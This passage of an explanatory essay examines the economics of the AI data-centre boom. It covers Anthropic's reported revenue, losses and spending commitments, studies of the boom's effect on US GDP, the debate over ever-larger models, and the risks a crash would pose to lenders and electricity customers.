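Someone outside the circle eventually has to pay for all this, and Anthropic's accounts show how much growth that requires. According to a securities filing of 2 November 2026, its third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. After an operating profit in the second quarter, it made an operating loss of $567 million, spending about $103 for every $100 it took in. Anthropic mainly blamed expensive short-term computing contracts. The net loss was $23.3 billion, but most of that was an accounting charge on notes that investors can convert into shares.

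Anthropic has also committed to spending about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure. At its third-quarter rate, its revenue is $68 billion a year, so the commitments equal about 13 years of revenue. If the payments were spread evenly over ten years, they would come to almost $90 billion a year. Revenue would have to rise by about a third to cover them, not including staff pay.

At the third quarter's growth rate of 47%, Anthropic would pass that point in one quarter. Growth had already slowed sharply from 144% the quarter before, and it will have to slow further as the company gets bigger. If growth stopped soon, Anthropic could not meet its commitments, but a few more quarters of growth, even at a much slower rate, would make them look manageable.

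The case for the spending is that customers are already paying. The IEA says that the main AI providers reported five times the revenue and three times the active users of a year earlier. Anthropic's expensive short-term contracts also suggest that demand had exceeded the capacity it had planned. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Federal Reserve economists, attributes the investment to both current and expected demand and finds that adoption is growing rapidly.

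Carollo and colleagues also give a reason for caution: most firms still use AI little or not at all, and its effect on productivity across the economy appears small. Investors are therefore paying mainly for growth they expect later. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) calculate that today's investment implies AI would add between 5 and 58 percentage points to cumulative GDP growth by 2030, depending on their assumptions. Even the lowest figure is large for so short a period, and the range is too wide to tell whether investors have judged correctly.

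### The effect on American output

The data-centre boom has done less for the American economy than its size suggests. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026) estimates that building data centres has raised US GDP by only about 0.3%. Furman, an economist who advised President Obama, simulated the economy with and without the boom in a model that the Federal Reserve uses.

Spending on data centres has added less to GDP than its size suggests, mostly because of imports. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres and their equipment was above its earlier trend by 1.3% of GDP, but about 1 percentage point of that went on imported equipment, which adds nothing directly to GDP because GDP counts only what a country produces. According to Furman, the rise in share prices has mattered more than the building of data centres, since people spend more when their shares are worth more.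 Together, the building and the rise in share prices have raised GDP by about 0.6% and cut unemployment by about 0.3 percentage points, of which the building alone accounts for only about 0.1 points.

Van Nieuwerburgh gave a very different impression in an interview with Columbia Business School, saying, "We'd basically be in a recession right now without data centers." Spending figures can make this look true if they don't subtract imports. They also leave out the Federal Reserve, which would probably have set lower interest rates without the boom, helping housebuilding and other investment. Furman finds that other private investment has fallen from 16.8% to 16.1% of GDP since 2023–24. He doesn't claim that data centres caused all of this fall, but businesses that have to pay more to borrow are among those who may lose from the boom.

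If data-centre building stopped and AI shares lost their gains, growth in Furman's model would be about half a percentage point lower in the next year and a quarter of a point lower the year after. That would hurt but would not be a recession. The effect on lenders is uncertain. Josh Bivens of the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank, also expects lost spending and lost stock-market wealth to cause most of the damage, but says that fragile financing could add to it and is much harder to assess.

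### Do models need to keep getting larger?

Much of this spending would be unnecessary if smaller models could do the same work. *Hype, Sustainability, and the Price of the Bigger-is-Better Paradigm in AI* (Varoquaux, Luccioni and Whittaker, 2025) argues that AI companies and researchers put too much faith in larger models. It says the benefits of a larger model level off on many tests, and cites an estimate that cutting the error rate on ImageNet, a test of image recognition, to 5% would take 567 times as much computing.

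They also argue that many useful tasks never needed a large model. In one study of hospital records, a simple statistical method called logistic regression did as well as deep learning, the method behind today's large models. A model of about 1 gigabyte outlines organs in medical scans well. Building ever larger models uses more and more energy, shuts out universities that cannot afford the computers, and leaves a few companies in charge of the technology.

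Later evidence supports their view of small models. In a 2024 study, Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance at language tasks had halved about every eight months, which means it fell by a factor of almost three each year. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, a small model also became about as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o.

Their claim about diminishing returns has held up less well. The leading models have kept improving quickly on tasks where smaller models failed. This improvement doesn't prove that size was responsible, because better training explains much of it, but it does show that the leading companies had not reached a limit.

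A small gain on a test can also matter a lot in practice. Suppose an agent needs 100 correct steps in a row to finish a job. If it gets each step right 99% of the time, it finishes about 37% of jobs. At 99.9%, it finishes about 90%. The improvement would look flat on a graph of test scores, but customers would pay far more for the second agent.

Efficiency gains have not reduced total electricity use, as Varoquaux and colleagues warned. Using a smaller model wherever it is good enough would save electricity. Companies that pay per task already have a reason to do this, but people on a fixed monthly subscription have little reason to.

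### Three claims about the spending

People who criticise data centres often merge three claims that need different evidence:

| Claim | Evidence that would support it | Would a better model answer it? |
|---|---|---|
| AI does not work | It fails at the tasks people buy it for | Yes |
| AI works but will not repay its cost | Revenue stays too low to cover computers and debt | Only if customers pay enough for the improvement |
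| AI will repay its cost while others bear the harm | AI companies profit while neighbours' bills rise | No, and higher profits could lead to more building |

An AI company's losses are poor evidence that AI does not work. Airlines carry billions of passengers a year, yet for much of their history they have earned low returns for investors because competition kept fares low. The same could happen with AI. If several companies offer equally good models, each has to cut its prices, and most of the benefit goes to customers. Open-weight models add to the pressure to cut prices.

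A data centre's yearly costs also depend on how long its computers last. In Van Nieuwerburgh's example, $5.6 billion of computers cost about $1.1 billion a year if they last five years and almost $1.9 billion if they last three. Rapid progress in chips could therefore make AI more useful while making a data centre built in 2025 less profitable.

AI companies' profits would not settle the complaints of people who live near data centres. If Anthropic and its competitors repaid every loan, a household in Dallas could still have paid for part of their grid connections. The household's complaint is about who pays, so a fairer electricity tariff would resolve it whether or not AI was profitable. Lenders and neighbours could also both lose money.

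### If the boom ends in a crash

A crash would show that investors had paid too much, but investors can overpay for a technology that works. Smith (2026), in *What the AI boom is doing for Americans*, recalls that the economist Paul Krugman predicted in 1998 that the internet would affect the economy no more than the fax machine had. Between 2000 and 2002, the Nasdaq index of mostly technology shares lost more than three-quarters of its value. People kept using the internet, and companies that survived the crash, such as Amazon, became some of the largest in the world. Judging the internet by share prices would have wrongly suggested that Krugman was right.

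Progress in AI could cause a crash. In January 2025, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of its market value in one day after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a capable model that it said had been cheap to train. Investors feared that AI companies would need fewer chips. If the energy and computing needed per task fell sixfold while use only tripled, half of today's capacity would be enough. Lenders could then lose heavily even though AI had become better and more popular.

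A crash could still slow the technology down. AI companies that could not borrow would train fewer large models, and some would close. But existing models would remain, and anyone could keep running the open-weight ones. The programmer Salvatore Sanfilippo thought that a financial collapse would not undo the change AI has made to programming.

After a crash, data centres might be worth less than the railway lines and fibre-optic cables left by earlier booms, which stayed useful for decades after their first owners went bankrupt. Computers make up about two-thirds of the cost of an AI data centre and may be out of date within a few years, though the building and power connection would last much longer.

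Power lines also last for decades, and utilities usually recover their cost slowly through customers' bills. If a data centre closed after five years, other local customers could keep paying for lines that nobody needed. Regulators can prevent this by making the data centre's owner pay in advance or guarantee a minimum payment for many years, but they have to do so before the utility builds the lines.
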